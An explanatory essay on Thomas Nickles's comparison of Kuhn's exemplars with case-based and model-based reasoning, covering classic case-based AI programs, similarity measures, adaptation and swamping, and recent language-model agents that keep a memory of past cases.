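# Thomas Nickles on Kuhn's exemplars as case-based and model-based reasoning

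## Kuhn's normal science and the question Nickles asks of it

Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996) was an American historian and philosopher of science whose best-known book is *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). The revolutions of the title are rare episodes in which one way of doing a science replaces another. Kuhn thought that scientists spend most of their time working in a settled field, where they solve new problems by modelling them on solved ones, without applying a set of rules. Between 1998 and 2002 the philosopher Thomas Nickles published three texts that compare this idea with case-based reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence that solves a new problem by finding a similar solved one and adapting its solution. Nickles wanted to know whether the comparison makes Kuhn's account more believable and what it shows to be missing from it.

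According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn*, Kuhn trained as a physicist at Harvard and moved into history and philosophy with the support of James Conant, the university's president. Conant had devised a course that taught undergraduates about science through historical case studies, and Kuhn taught in it. According to Nickles (2002), in his edited collection *Thomas Kuhn*, Kuhn repeatedly traced most of his ideas about method to his time as a physics student and then to his struggle to make sense of Aristotle's writings on motion for those undergraduates.

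### Puzzles

Normal science is Kuhn's name for research in a settled field, which extends an accepted achievement rather than testing it. Kuhn (1962), in *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving*, the fourth chapter of *Structure*, gives the moon as an example. Eighteenth-century scientists repeatedly failed to derive its observed motion from Newton's laws. Some of them suggested replacing the inverse-square law of gravity with one that deviated from it at small distances. Kuhn comments that this would have defined a new puzzle and left the old one unsolved. Scientists kept the law, and in 1750 one of them found out how to apply it successfully. Most of the people involved saw the problem as a test of their own skill rather than of Newton's laws.

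"Puzzle" is a technical term here for a research problem that practitioners expect to be able to solve with the resources they already have. A problem can be important without being a puzzle. Kuhn says that pressing problems such as a cure for cancer and a lasting peace are often not puzzles, because they may have no solution, and he compares them to a jigsaw whose pieces come at random from two different boxes. A good puzzle has a roughly foreseeable answer, but it is uncertain how to reach it. Several of Coulomb's contemporaries had predicted what he would find when he measured electrical attraction, but he still had to design apparatus whose results the existing theory could absorb. Kuhn contrasts this with computing ephemerides (tables of the future positions of heavenly bodies). Scientists regularly spurn this job, even though the data are often just as significant, because it mostly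 repeats a procedure they have been through before.

Because normal scientists are assured that their problems have answers, Kuhn thought that a failure to come near the expected result usually reflects on the scientist, not on nature. The same assurance also lets a community reject problems it cannot state with its own tools, including some that matter a good deal to everyone else. Kuhn thought this was one reason normal science seems to progress so fast.

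### Two senses of "paradigm"

A paradigm supplies both the puzzles and the confidence that they have answers, but Kuhn used the word too freely. Kindi recalls in *Kuhn's Paradigms* that one critic, Margaret Masterman, counted twenty-one uses of it in *Structure*. In a Postscript written in 1969 for the second edition (1970), Kuhn distinguished two senses. In the narrow sense, which Nickles's argument is about, a paradigm is an exemplar: a concrete solved problem that a scientific community uses as a model for solving others. In the wide sense, for which Kuhn proposed the name "disciplinary matrix", it is all of a research community's shared commitments, including generalisations such as Newton's laws, pictures of what the world is made of, values, and the exemplars themselves.

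Kindi retells, from Kuhn's last interview, how the idea came to him. He had drafted a chapter on revolutions without great difficulty and then got stuck on normal science. On the standard view of what a theory is, scientists in a settled field should agree on axioms and definitions, but Kuhn knew from history that they had not. They shared instead a stock of worked problems that recur in textbooks, lectures and laboratory exercises.

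The word "paradigm" came from grammar, where "amo, amas, amat" is a paradigm for conjugating other Latin verbs. Kuhn warned that paradigms work differently in science. A pupil who conjugates "laudo" by following "amo" copies mechanically, and another regular verb would have served just as well as the model. He preferred a comparison with common law, in which a decision becomes a precedent that later courts extend to new circumstances. In old age he regretted having also used the word for whole traditions. Kindi thinks he had less reason for regret than he supposed, because following an exemplar is how a tradition starts.

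### More routine, less methodical

Kuhn's picture of science offended both the logical positivists and Karl Popper. The positivists, among them Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel, used formal logic to analyse science. Popper held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation, and he admired the bold thinkers who take that risk. Nickles sums up Kuhn's reply to both as the claim that scientific work is "far more routinized yet far less methodical" than they had imagined, and he asks how that is possible.

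It does look like a contradiction. If an activity is routine, somebody ought to be able to write the routine down, and the written version is a method. Nickles observes that computer scientists expect to find an algorithm for an activity to the degree that it is routine. People who deny that science has a method also tend towards the romantic picture, in which discoveries come to geniuses out of nowhere. Nickles names Popper as a famous proponent of this picture and objects that it leaves historians, sociologists and philosophers with very little to explain.

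Kuhn answers by denying that a routine has to consist of rules. The members of a field have all trained on the same problems, using the same or similar textbooks, and they approach a new problem by looking for a solved one that it resembles. The work is routine because their shared examples lead them to expect much the same things of a problem and its answer, but it is unmethodical because nobody gets from the old solution to the new one by following instructions they could recite. Kuhn points out that scientists can agree that a Newton or a Maxwell has solved a group of problems, apparently for good, and still disagree about which abstract features make the solution permanent. They may not even notice the disagreement, and they seem able to continue their shared practice without settling it.

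Kuhn's text is less tidy than this suggests. In the chapter on puzzles, he spends several pages on rules and treats them as part of what a puzzle is. A jigsaw solver must use all the pieces, plain side down, and a man who builds an instrument to measure wavelengths must show from accepted optical theory that it measures wavelengths. To make this work, Kuhn broadens "rule" so that it occasionally means no more than an established viewpoint or a preconception. He waits until the end to say that paradigms "can guide research even in the absence of rules." He claims only that rules don't account for everything scientists' practice has in common, which is weaker than denying that scientists have rules, and easier to defend.

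Whether Kuhn's account makes science "less methodical" depends on what counts as a method. If a method has to be a set of rules, Kuhn left science with hardly any. But Nickles sees no reason to define the word so strictly. If exemplars do most of what philosophers expected rules to do, then matching new puzzles to old ones is also a method. In that case, *Structure* offers a different theory of scientific method, though many readers thought it rejected the whole idea.

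Routine in this sense can lead to remarkable results. Nickles takes an example from the sociologist Barry Barnes, who took it from Kuhn's historical work. In the 1820s Sadi Carnot arrived at what physicists now call the Carnot cycle, and at an early form of the second law of thermodynamics, while working with the old theory that heat is a substance called caloric. Kuhn placed Carnot in the engineering tradition to which he belonged, which makes his choice of problems and his way of attacking them much easier to understand. Compared with the other heat theorists of his day, he looks like a prophet who got modern answers from a badly mistaken theory. One well-chosen case cannot show how often routine work leads to such results, but it does show that tradition-bound work need not be dull.

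### Nickles's texts

Nickles edited two volumes on scientific discovery in 1980 and was chair of philosophy at the University of Nevada, Reno, when the last of his three texts appeared. The earliest, "Kuhn, Historical Philosophy of Science, and Case-Based Reasoning" (1998), was published in an issue of the journal *Configurations* devoted to Kuhn. "Historical philosophy of science" refers to the generation of philosophers who, after Kuhn and a few others, tried to learn about scientific method from episodes in the history of science. In 2002 Nickles noted the irony that, although Kuhn's work had inspired these philosophers, few were willing to give up rules of method, and they were rather casual about choosing supporting episodes. He suggested that a more Kuhnian approach would be to use well-chosen episodes themselves as exemplars, without extracting rules from them.

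*Kuhnian Puzzle Solving and Schema Theory* (Nickles 2000) adds schema theory to the comparison. A schema is a mental structure for a type of situation, with slots for details and default values for some of them. Nickles reads the early Kuhn as anticipating both schema theory and case-based reasoning, and he hopes that the two together will "to some degree" legitimise Kuhn's rejection of rule-based problem solving. But he also expects them to expose ambiguities in Kuhn's work, above all in his notion of an exemplar.

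The 2002 chapter, "Normal Science: From Logic to Case-Based and Model-Based Reasoning", takes up both comparisons and adds model-based reasoning, which means reasoning by building, inspecting or running a model of a situation rather than by deriving sentences from other sentences. Someone who pictures a row of gears and imagines turning the first to see which way the last one goes is reasoning this way.

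Nickles returned to the subject in "Some Puzzles about Kuhn's Exemplars", a chapter in a 2012 collection on *Structure* edited by Vasso Kindi and Theodore Arabatzis. He still counts Kuhn's treatment of exemplars among the more successful attempts to explain how science works, but he is blunter about its faults than before. He argues that if exemplars are supposed to be fixed and permanent parts of a normal science, they rarely or never exist.

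Nickles's chapter *Normal Science* (2002) deals only with the "early" Kuhn of *Structure* and the related essays of the 1960s and 1970s. This limit matters because Kuhn later turned to questions of meaning and translation. Kindi notes that he stopped focusing even on the word "exemplar" and came to prefer terms such as "lexicon" and "taxonomy". Nickles's "early" Kuhn is roughly the one Sankey (2003), in *Thomas Kuhn*, a review of the collection, calls the "middle" Kuhn, who stressed exemplars and similarity in about 1970.

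Nickles also disagrees with Kuhn about what was valuable in the book. Kuhn, like most philosophers, tended to see his claims about revolutions as his original contribution. Nickles sides with the historians and sociologists, most of whom thought normal science was the more important topic, and he calls its problems more promising for understanding inquiry in general. One reason is that he thinks later cognitive psychology has vindicated Kuhn's departures from the standard theories of cognition. Another is that Kuhn's most informative description of revolutionary science is that it is not normal, so whatever is worth saving in his account of revolutions may depend on his account of normal science.

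### What Kuhn said, what Nickles adds, and what scientists do

It helps to distinguish what Kuhn said, what Nickles adds in interpreting him, and what is true of scientists, because each needs a different kind of evidence.

Kuhn's texts contain no theory of case-based reasoning, a field that emerged in the 1980s and 1990s, some two decades after *Structure*. Kuhn did cite psychology in the book, including Gestalt theory and Jerome Bruner's experiments on perception, but Nickles finds that he took remarkably little interest in the cognitive psychology of the decades that followed. According to Bird's *What can cognitive science tell us about scientific revolutions?* (2012), the psychological side of *Structure* was poorly received, and Kuhn did not develop it in his later published work.

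The case-based reading is therefore Nickles's own. He calls it "natural to reinterpret" Kuhn in this way and grants that he has often gone beyond Kuhn's own account. Kindi objects that the reading credits Kuhn with an interest in modelling human reasoning that he did not really have. This seems right about Kuhn's intentions, but it does limited harm to Nickles's reading, since he says he is extending Kuhn. Her other objection, which concerns the comparison with legal precedent, is more awkward for him. Champions of case-based reasoning often liken it to the use of precedents in law, and Kuhn also drew on that comparison for his own purposes. Kindi argues that a lawyer studies the details of a precedent to find out whether the new case is like it. In scientific training, as Kuhn describes it, students are given exercises already presented as similar to the worked example, and they can forget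 the particular numbers once they have acquired the skill. If Kindi is right, the likeness fails because the student does not have to judge whether the cases are alike, which is most of a case-based reasoner's work.

What scientists actually do is a question for psychology and history, and neither Kuhn's text nor Nickles's can settle it. Kuhn said that a physicist models a new problem on an old one. The idea that she retrieves a similar problem from memory and adapts it comes from Nickles's comparison with computer programs. A program that solves problems from a store of cases shows only that this method can work, not that her memory contains such a store. Nickles doubts that it does, at least for the exercises on which she trained. An expert could easily reconstruct those when needed, and many studies suggest that human memory does not work by keeping vast numbers of separate snapshots.

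## How a case-based reasoning program solves a problem

A case-based reasoning program contains a store of solved problems, whether or not a physicist's memory does. Its designers have to decide how it files each one, finds it again and adapts it to a new problem. Kuhn could leave these decisions open because he was not building a program.

Case-based reasoning grew out of the work on memory that Roger Schank, a researcher in artificial intelligence, did at Yale. In a 1982 book, Schank gave a central place to reminding, in which a new situation brings earlier ones to mind, and described memory as reorganising itself as experience accumulates. In their survey *Case-Based Reasoning* (1994), whose vocabulary the field still uses, Aamodt and Plaza name CYRUS as the first program that might count as a case-based reasoner. Janet Kolodner, a member of Schank's group, described CYRUS in 1983. It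 answered questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State. Several later programs adopted its way of organising memory. By 1993, when Kolodner's textbook appeared, companies were selling tools for building case-based systems.

Work on legal reasoning also contributed to the field. Edwina Rissland's group at the University of Massachusetts built HYPO, which uses precedents to argue both sides of a dispute rather than reach a single answer. Aamodt and Plaza trace the idea of case-based reasoning back to Wittgenstein, who observed that no list of necessary and sufficient features will define an everyday concept such as "chair". Their history of the field does not mention Kuhn.

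The word "exemplar" can mislead here because in this literature it often means only a stored member of a category. An "exemplar-based" program only classifies, giving each new item the label of the most similar stored item. The nearest counterpart to Kuhn's exemplar is a full case, which contains both a problem and its solution.

In *CBR in Context*, the opening chapter of a collection on case-based reasoning, Leake (1996) says the method assumes that similar problems have similar solutions and that the kinds of problem seen before tend to come up again. If either assumption fails, a library of old cases is of little use.

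Aamodt and Plaza divide the work into four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. The program finds an old case, uses it to propose a solution, tests and repairs the proposal, and stores what is worth keeping.

### Finding the old case

Retrieval starts with a description of the new problem, often incomplete, and ends with the stored case that matches it best. Aamodt and Plaza imagine a doctor whose patient reminds him of one he treated two weeks ago. The old diagnosis may help if the symptoms reminded him of the earlier patient, but it won't if hair colour did. A program can make the same mistake by matching on features that are easy to record but have no bearing on the solution. It can also miss a good case because nobody filed it under the feature that now matters.

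Researchers call the filing problem "indexing". An index is a feature, with a value, that leads the program to a case. CYRUS grouped similar episodes under what Aamodt and Plaza call a generalised episode, which lists the features its cases share and the indices that distinguish them. For example, all of Vance's diplomatic meetings might go under one generalised episode, with "country: Egypt" as an index leading to one of them. If a second meeting had the same index, the program would create a narrower generalised episode for the pair. So even the first case-based program formed generalisations as a by-product of filing.

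The program stores a case under every index that distinguishes it from its neighbours, so the number of indices can grow explosively as cases are added. CYRUS limited this growth by allowing only a small vocabulary of indices, so its designer had decided in advance which differences between cases the program could use.

PROTOS, a program by Ray Bareiss and Bruce Porter, files cases differently. It links features directly to categories and ranks the cases in each category from most to least typical. It also records "difference links" between cases that are nearly the same. If the first match looks weak, the program follows these links to a similar case and tries that instead.

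### A score for similarity

Many programs turn likeness into a number. For each feature, the program computes a similarity *s* between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (identical) and multiplies it by a weight *w*, which stands for how much the feature matters. It adds up the products and divides by the sum of the weights:

similarity = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Suppose that a medical program compares patients by symptoms, age and medical history, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Old patient A resembles the new one closely in symptoms (0.9) but not in age (0.2) or history (0.4). Old patient B has rather different symptoms (0.4) but matches well in age and history (0.9 each). The weights add up to 1, so the division changes nothing:

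- A: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.59
- B: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.65

The program retrieves B. If the weights are changed to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, A scores 0.71 and B scores 0.55, so the program retrieves A and proposes a different treatment, even though nothing about the three patients has changed. The shift doesn't have to be large. If age and history keep their relative importance of three to two, the program switches to A once the weight on symptoms passes about 0.55.

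So a good deal depends on where the weights come from. The designers of PATDEX, a German program for diagnosing technical faults, set the parameters of its similarity measure while analysing the domain. The program also keeps a table of how relevant each feature is to each diagnosis, and adjusts it after successes and failures. PROTOS attaches an importance to each feature of each stored case. (Whether such weights are rules under another name is a question for the argument about rules.)

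Whatever the weights, the formula also lets a strong match on one feature make up for a weak match on another, and it cannot count age only when the symptom is chest pain. Aamodt and Plaza describe programs that avoid this by using general knowledge of the domain, which someone must supply, to explain why two cases match, and then choosing the case with the strongest explanation.

### Reusing, testing and storing

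In the reuse step, the program uses the retrieved case to propose a solution to the new problem. In simple classification, it copies the old answer. Otherwise, it has to work out which parts of the old solution still apply given the differences between the two problems. The step fails when the program keeps a part that depended on something peculiar to the old problem.

A program can adapt an old solution by altering the answer, which Aamodt and Plaza call transformational reuse, or by replaying the method that produced it, which they call derivational reuse. Someone who planned a trip from Leeds to Paris last year and now has to get to Brussels could take the old itinerary and change the last leg. Or she could go back over her reasoning. She had ruled out flying because of her luggage, looked for the cheapest train to London, and then checked what ran through the Channel Tunnel. Repeating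 those decisions for Brussels might give a quite different itinerary.

To alter an old answer, a program needs a set of permitted changes and a way to choose among them based on how the new problem differs from the old one, but it doesn't need to record how anyone arrived at the answer. To replay a method, it needs a much fuller record, including the goals, the reasons for each choice and the attempts that failed. Analogy/Prodigy, a planning program, replays methods. It tries the choices that succeeded last time, avoids the ones that failed, and returns to ordinary planning if the old plan stops working. When Kuhn wrote that scientists model one solution on another, he could have meant either process. A textbook that prints only the finished solution is better suited to altering an answer than to replaying a method.

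Revision tests the proposed solution and repairs it if necessary. The test usually happens outside the program, when somebody applies the solution or a teacher grades it. A medical treatment may need months to show its effect, and until then the program has to mark the case as unevaluated.

CHEF, Kristian Hammond's program for inventing recipes, tests its proposals on an internal simulation of cooking. When a recipe fails in the simulation, CHEF uses causal knowledge to explain why and adds steps that prevent the failure. It also stores the kind of situation that led to the failure, so it can predict the same fault in later recipes before it finishes planning them. CHEF would still accept a recipe that fails in a real kitchen for a reason the simulation leaves out.

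In the last step, retention, the program uses the solved and tested problem to update its library. It must choose what to keep (the solution alone, or also its explanation and the failed attempts) and how to index it. PROTOS may discard a case that barely differs from one it already has, or merge the two. The program can also adjust its indices, strengthening the features that led it to a helpful case and weakening those that led it to a useless one. This improves its judgments of similarity without anyone rewriting the similarity measure. If a case is indexed badly, the program can fail to retrieve it later when it would be useful.

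### CASEY

Phyllis Koton's CASEY, a program that diagnoses heart failure, shows how the steps fit together. It was the subject of her 1988 doctoral thesis at MIT. Koton built it around an existing program to get that program's answers faster. The existing program reasoned from a causal model of the disease that Aamodt and Plaza describe as complex and slow.

Each case in CASEY's library contains a patient's observed features, the causal explanation behind the diagnosis, and a list of the internal states for which there was evidence. The cases are indexed mainly by these internal states and only secondarily by symptoms. For a new patient, CASEY uses the causal model to find states that would explain the observed features, then looks for old cases filed under the same states. Two patients with different symptoms can therefore count as alike if the same internal states explain both sets of symptoms.

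CASEY then adapts the old explanation. It uses rules that each pair a kind of difference between two patients with a change to make to the explanation. It also searches the old explanation for other states that could account for the new patient's data, which is quicker than searching the whole causal model. If none of this yields a correct solution, CASEY solves the problem using the full model and stores the result as a new case.

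CASEY's design is elegant, but it doesn't show that cases can replace general knowledge. The program uses the causal model to index its cases, falls back on that model when the cases fail, and uses rules to adapt them. The cases mostly add speed. Experienced doctors may still work in much the same way, since they know the physiology but rarely have to start from it.

### Why adaptation is the hard part

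Nickles, following Leake, calls adaptation the main difficulty for case-based reasoning. Leake described it in 1996 as a "central open challenge". Case-based programs appealed to people because experts find it hard to state the rules they work by, and some fields have no adequate rules, but most experts will readily describe cases they have dealt with. The difficulty is that most of these programs still use rules to adapt an old case to a new problem, and writing those rules well requires the theory of the domain whose absence made cases attractive.

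Many designers responded by leaving adaptation out. Leake describes "retrieve and propose" systems, which find a relevant case and leave a person to adapt it and judge the result. One of the best known, Clavier, helped workers at Lockheed load an autoclave, a large oven for treating aircraft parts. Different materials need different heating, and there are always more parts than will fit. Aamodt and Plaza report that no theory of the job existed. Only a few experienced people had the skill. Clavier suggested layouts from its library and commented on layouts that users proposed. It entered regular use in 1990.

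CASEY adapts its own cases, in a field where a causal model was already available. Clavier had no such model, and people adapted its cases. These two programs fit Leake's diagnosis that automatic adaptation needs general knowledge from some source, though two examples are too few to establish a general rule.

In 1986, engineers at General Dynamics' Electric Boat Division started with a rule-based program to help choose and fit valves in ships' pipelines. It did well in early tests but soon proved brittle and hard to maintain, and by 1990 they had a case-based program in operation. It handled 20,000 problems over about ten months, and the company estimated that it cut costs by about a tenth. Its success was partly due to the old rules, which the engineers had used to structure the new cases and fill the first library.

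Leake was hopeful about one remedy, which is to consider adaptation when choosing a case. The case that looks most like the new problem may be hard to adapt, while a less similar one may need only a small change. Some programs therefore measure similarity by how easily they could adapt the case, so similarity depends on what the program can do as well as on the two problems.

### Swamping

A case-based program is supposed to improve with experience, but each new case also gives it more to search. In *The Utility Problem in Case-Based Reasoning*, Francis and Ram describe how knowledge that a program acquires to perform better can make it perform worse. They distinguish problems caused by badly designed learning methods from the slowdown caused by growth itself, since a larger memory takes longer to search and match. Nickles also raises what researchers call the swamping problem, in which the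 time spent searching a large case library outweighs the benefit of having it.

A little arithmetic shows why it arises. Suppose a program compares the new problem with every stored case, and each comparison takes a time *c*. With *n* cases, it spends *cn* on searching and then some further time *a(n)* on adapting what it found:

total time = cn + a(n)

Each added case increases the first term by *c*. It speeds the program up only if it reduces the second term, *a(n)*, by more than *c*, by providing a closer match that needs less work. Early cases probably do this. But *a(n)* cannot fall below zero, so the reductions must eventually become smaller than *c*, and after that every additional case slows the program down.

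Indices help because the program no longer has to look at every case, and parallel hardware helps too. A program can also leave out cases that add nothing. Leake lists working systems with libraries of 16,000, 25,000 and 87,000 cases, the largest for forecasting the load on power plants, so swamping did not prevent large libraries even on the computers of the time. The problem is not limited to case-based programs. In *A Comparative Utility Analysis of Case-Based Reasoning and Control-Rule Learning Systems*, Francis and Ram went on to compare programs that store cases with programs that learn rules for controlling their own search. Their analysis suggested that the case-based programs are less susceptible to the problem.

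### Language-model agents with a memory of cases

Case-based reasoning has recently returned in agents built on language models. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, produces text from what it learned in training. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser. Agents usually start each new task from scratch. Training the model further would help, but it is expensive, so researchers have begun to give agents an external memory of past attempts.

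*Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this type and explicitly presents it as case-based reasoning. One language model, the planner, breaks a question into subtasks, and a second, the executor, carries them out with search engines, code and other tools. Each case records a task, the plan the system followed, and whether it succeeded. Before planning, the system retrieves a few cases and gives them to the planner along with the new question. When the task is over, the system adds the new case to the library without changing the language models.

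The design fits in one line. Let *s* be the current task, *M* the library, *c* a case in it and *a* a plan. The probability that the agent adopts plan *a* is

π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) · p(a | s, c)

where the sum runs over all the cases in the library, μ is the probability of retrieving case *c*, and *p* is the probability that the language model produces plan *a* when it sees the task together with that case. If there are two cases, which the system retrieves with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the model would produce the plan with probability 0.8 after seeing the first and 0.1 after seeing the second, the total is 0.48 + 0.04 = 0.52. All the learning takes place in μ and *M*.

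Zhou and colleagues tried two ways of retrieving cases. The simpler one converts each task description into a list of numbers and picks the stored tasks whose lists point in the direction most similar to the new task's. The other trains a small neural network on past results to estimate how likely a case is to lead to success on a task, and picks the cases with the highest estimates. This second method selects cases by how likely they are to help rather than by how similar they look, much as Leake wanted.

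The formula has no separate term for adaptation, which happens inside *p*, where the language model reads an old plan and writes a new one. The designers at Lockheed and MIT had no such component. Earlier designers had to write rules for adaptation, whereas a language model uses the extensive general knowledge it gained in training. Adaptation is still difficult, but it now happens inside the model, where it is hard to inspect.

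Zhou and colleagues measured what the cases contribute by running the same system with the case memory switched off. They tested it on Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 difficult academic questions; SimpleQA, which has 4,330 short factual questions; and the DeepResearcher collection of questions that require web research. The first figure in each pair is F1, which measures overlap with the reference answer. The second is a partial-match score from another language model, which compares the meanings of the two answers.

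| Test | Without case memory | With case memory |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 22.2 / 17.4 | 26.7 / 24.4 |
| SimpleQA | 81.0 / 89.7 | 84.7 / 95.0 |
| DeepResearcher | 59.9 / 72.2 | 66.6 / 80.4 |

The memory raised scores on all three by 3.7 to 8.2 points. Zhou and colleagues also filled the library with cases from four of the DeepResearcher question sets and tested the system on the other three, whose questions have a different style. Scores there rose by 4.7 to 9.6 points, which is better evidence that the agent can use past cases to solve a new kind of problem.

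The evidence that it keeps learning is weaker. Over five rounds on DeepResearcher, accuracy rose from 80.46 to 85.44 per cent with the better of the two retrieval methods. Without any case memory it rose slightly more, from 78.65 to 84.47 per cent, ending only about one point behind. Something other than the cases, perhaps just the repeated attempts, must account for most of the improvement.

A few cases were enough. In a separate comparison on DeepResearcher, retrieving one case raised F1 from 59.9 to 63.6, retrieving four raised it to 64.5, and retrieving thirty-two raised it only to 63.9. *Just-in-Time Memory* (2026) reports a similar result for a system that retrieves past attempts at a simulated shopping task, where the success rate differed by less than two points between three cases and five. Swamping concerns the size of the library rather than the number of cases retrieved from it,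 so neither result tests for it. Zhou and colleagues criticize most agent systems for adding cases without selecting among them, but their own system also adds every finished task, and with only about 3,000 training examples its library soon stopped gaining much that was new. The examples are also benchmark questions with known answers. *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (2026) makes the same criticism of most research on agent memory and argues for building on cases from real professional work.

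Some programs store lessons drawn from cases instead of the cases themselves. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) says that case-based memory is faithful to events because it stores records of them with little processing, but that raw records are inefficient to search and take up much of the limited text a model can read at once. *ReasoningBank* (2025) describes a system that stores lessons. A language model judges whether an attempt succeeded, and the system then extracts a strategy from a success or a warning from a failure. *Memory as Belief* (2026) goes further. It instructs the model to write transferable rules, procedures and checks, not to summarize the problem just solved, and to remove particular names and numbers unless they are generally reusable. The memory then holds a rule in plain English, without most of the details of the original case.

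## The argument that solved examples do the work of rules

Most philosophers of science before Kuhn thought that a student first learns a theory and some rules for applying it, and that the problems at the end of the chapter only give him practice. A memory that keeps general rules and drops the cases fits this view of scientific knowledge. Kuhn argued almost the reverse in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. He wrote in the Postscript that a student starts to learn about nature by doing problems, and that without them the laws he has memorised would have little empirical content. In the book's fifth section, "The Priority of Paradigms", Kuhn argues, for four reasons, that scientists work from solved examples and need few rules. Nickles restated the four reasons in 2002 and added evidence from the history of artificial intelligence, which Kuhn had not used.

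### Kuhn's four reasons

Kuhn began with the difficulty he had, as a historian, in finding a specialty's rules. Its exemplars were fairly easy to identify, because the same worked problems recur in its teaching. To find the rules, he had to compare these problems with one another and with current research reports, and work out what the members of the group had abstracted from them. Some of his generalisations always seemed slightly too strong, and however he phrased them, some members would almost certainly have rejected them.

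He compared this with the difficulty of saying what all games have in common. Wittgenstein had concluded that they need not share anything, and that people call a new activity a game because it resembles, in various overlapping ways, activities they already call games. Kuhn added that the world must contain gaps between such families. If games shaded gradually into other activities, our success in naming them would be evidence that we had some common characteristic in mind.

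The difficulty is real, but it shows less than Kuhn wanted. English speakers almost always say "a big red ball" rather than "a red big ball", though few could state the rule for ordering adjectives. Scientists may likewise follow rules they cannot state.

Kuhn's next reason is that scientists never learn laws and concepts apart from their applications. A new theory comes with applications, and these or similar ones accompany it into the textbooks. If a student of Newtonian dynamics ever discovers what "force" and "mass" mean, he does so more by watching people apply the concepts to problems and joining in than from the definitions. His problems get harder as he approaches his doctorate, and fewer of them have complete precedents, but he still models them closely on earlier achievements.

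Kuhn considered the objection that students intuitively abstract rules along the way. He wrote that "one is at liberty to suppose" this, but he saw little reason to believe it, because scientists who talk well about the hypotheses behind their current research are little better than laymen at describing the established bases of their field. This is the same evidence as before, that people cannot state the rules. Kuhn also calls the difficulty of finding rules a corollary of the way scientists learn, so the two reasons are not independent. Learning from examples can also produce a rule. Small children say "goed", which they have probably never heard from an adult, because they have picked up the regular past tense from other verbs.

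Rules also become prominent when scientists stop trusting their examples. Before a field has an agreed paradigm, its members often argue about legitimate methods, problems and standards of solution. These arguments almost disappear during normal science and return just before and during a revolution. The change from Newtonian to quantum mechanics set off many debates about the standards of physics, and Kuhn noted in 1962 that some were still going on. The idea that scientists follow rules would not by itself predict this pattern. But the pattern concerns when scientists talk about rules, and they may follow them at other times too, just as chess players follow the rules of chess but seldom discuss them until somebody makes an illegal move.

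Finally, Kuhn argued that exemplars explain how a revolution can be small. Explicit rules, where they exist, are usually shared by a very broad group. All physical scientists learn the laws of quantum mechanics, for example, but some go on to study how those laws apply to chemistry and others how they apply to solids. A change in one of these applications can be revolutionary for one specialty without affecting the rest of physics. Kuhn illustrated the effect of specialisation with an investigator who asked a distinguished physicist and an eminent chemist whether a single atom of helium was a molecule. The chemist said yes, because it behaves like one in the kinetic theory of gases, while the physicist said no, because it has no molecular spectrum.

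The helium story is good evidence that people with different training classify the same thing differently. But it is odd evidence against rules, because Kuhn explains each man's answer by a criterion that anyone could write down as a rule, and rules can be as specific to a field as examples can.

Scientists could still be following rules they cannot state, and more interviews with them would not exclude that possibility. Nickles turned to artificial intelligence, where researchers had tried to write the rules down and run them as programs.

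### The argument from artificial intelligence

Nickles says that the short history of artificial intelligence provides evidence that "Kuhn may be right", because no other field has worked so hard to turn ideas about method into automatic procedures for solving problems. If good problem solving consisted of following rules, programs that followed rules should have become good at it. His argument has three premises:

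1. Programs that used general rules of reasoning could solve few problems.
2. Programs that used experts' own rules were hard to build, because experts could not supply a coherent set.
3. Programs that used solved cases offered an alternative.

The leading example of general rules is the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed with Cliff Shaw from the late 1950s. It compared the current state of a problem with the goal, picked out a difference between them, and looked for a step that would reduce it. The procedure was not specific to any subject. Nickles calls the program disappointing because it had little power and its rules applied only to well-defined, highly constrained problems.

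This is fair to the General Problem Solver, which could solve puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi but never came close to doing scientific research. What this shows about Kuhn is less clear. A philosopher who thinks that physicists follow rules probably has in mind rules with some physics in them, such as the conservation of energy, and the program had none. Its weakness suggests that a problem solver needs knowledge of the subject, which might come as rules or as examples. Nickles also describes the puzzles of normal science as "well defined and highly constrained", which is nearly how he describes the program's problems. If general rules suit such problems, they suit most of the problems Kuhn's scientists work on. The argument therefore has to rest on the program's poor performance, because the restriction on its problems, if anything, counts against it.

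In the late 1960s researchers began to build "expert systems" by asking specialists for the facts and rules they used and programming a computer to apply them. Getting the rules was much harder than the researchers had expected. Some experts had difficulty supplying any. Others gave rules that often looked like justifications invented afterwards, and sometimes contradicted rules they had just given for a different problem. Researchers called this the knowledge elicitation bottleneck, or Feigenbaum's problem, after Edward Feigenbaum, a founder of the approach. Nickles points out that it was far easier to collect worked problems, as textbook writers had long done.

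The bottleneck is the best evidence in the argument because engineers with no stake in Kuhn's philosophy ran into the same difficulty he had met as a historian. Nickles writes that Kuhn's "prediction" came true, putting the word in quotation marks because Kuhn had made no forecast about computers.

But some expert systems worked, which the overall verdict of "rather disappointing" leaves out. DENDRAL, which a Stanford group began in 1965, used chemists' rules to work out the structure of organic molecules from mass spectra. MYCIN, also from Stanford, used several hundred rules to recommend antibiotics. In a blind test in 1979, outside specialists rated its prescriptions for meningitis patients at least as highly as those of the Stanford faculty, though MYCIN never went into routine use. Digital Equipment Corporation used XCON, which grew to thousands of rules, to configure customers' computer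 orders throughout the 1980s.

DENDRAL is the most awkward of these for Nickles, because interpreting spectra is routine scientific work and the program did it with rules. A companion program, Meta-DENDRAL, derived new rules of the same kind from examples. So even when experts cannot state a rule, it may be possible to derive one from the cases they have solved.

Nickles also faults expert systems for slowing down as they gained knowledge, whereas human experts often speed up, and for being brittle, meaning that changes to their knowledge could badly disrupt them. Case-based programs also slow down as they grow, so slowness is no reason to prefer them. Brittleness is a stronger objection, and it was part of the reason the engineers at Electric Boat switched from rules to cases.

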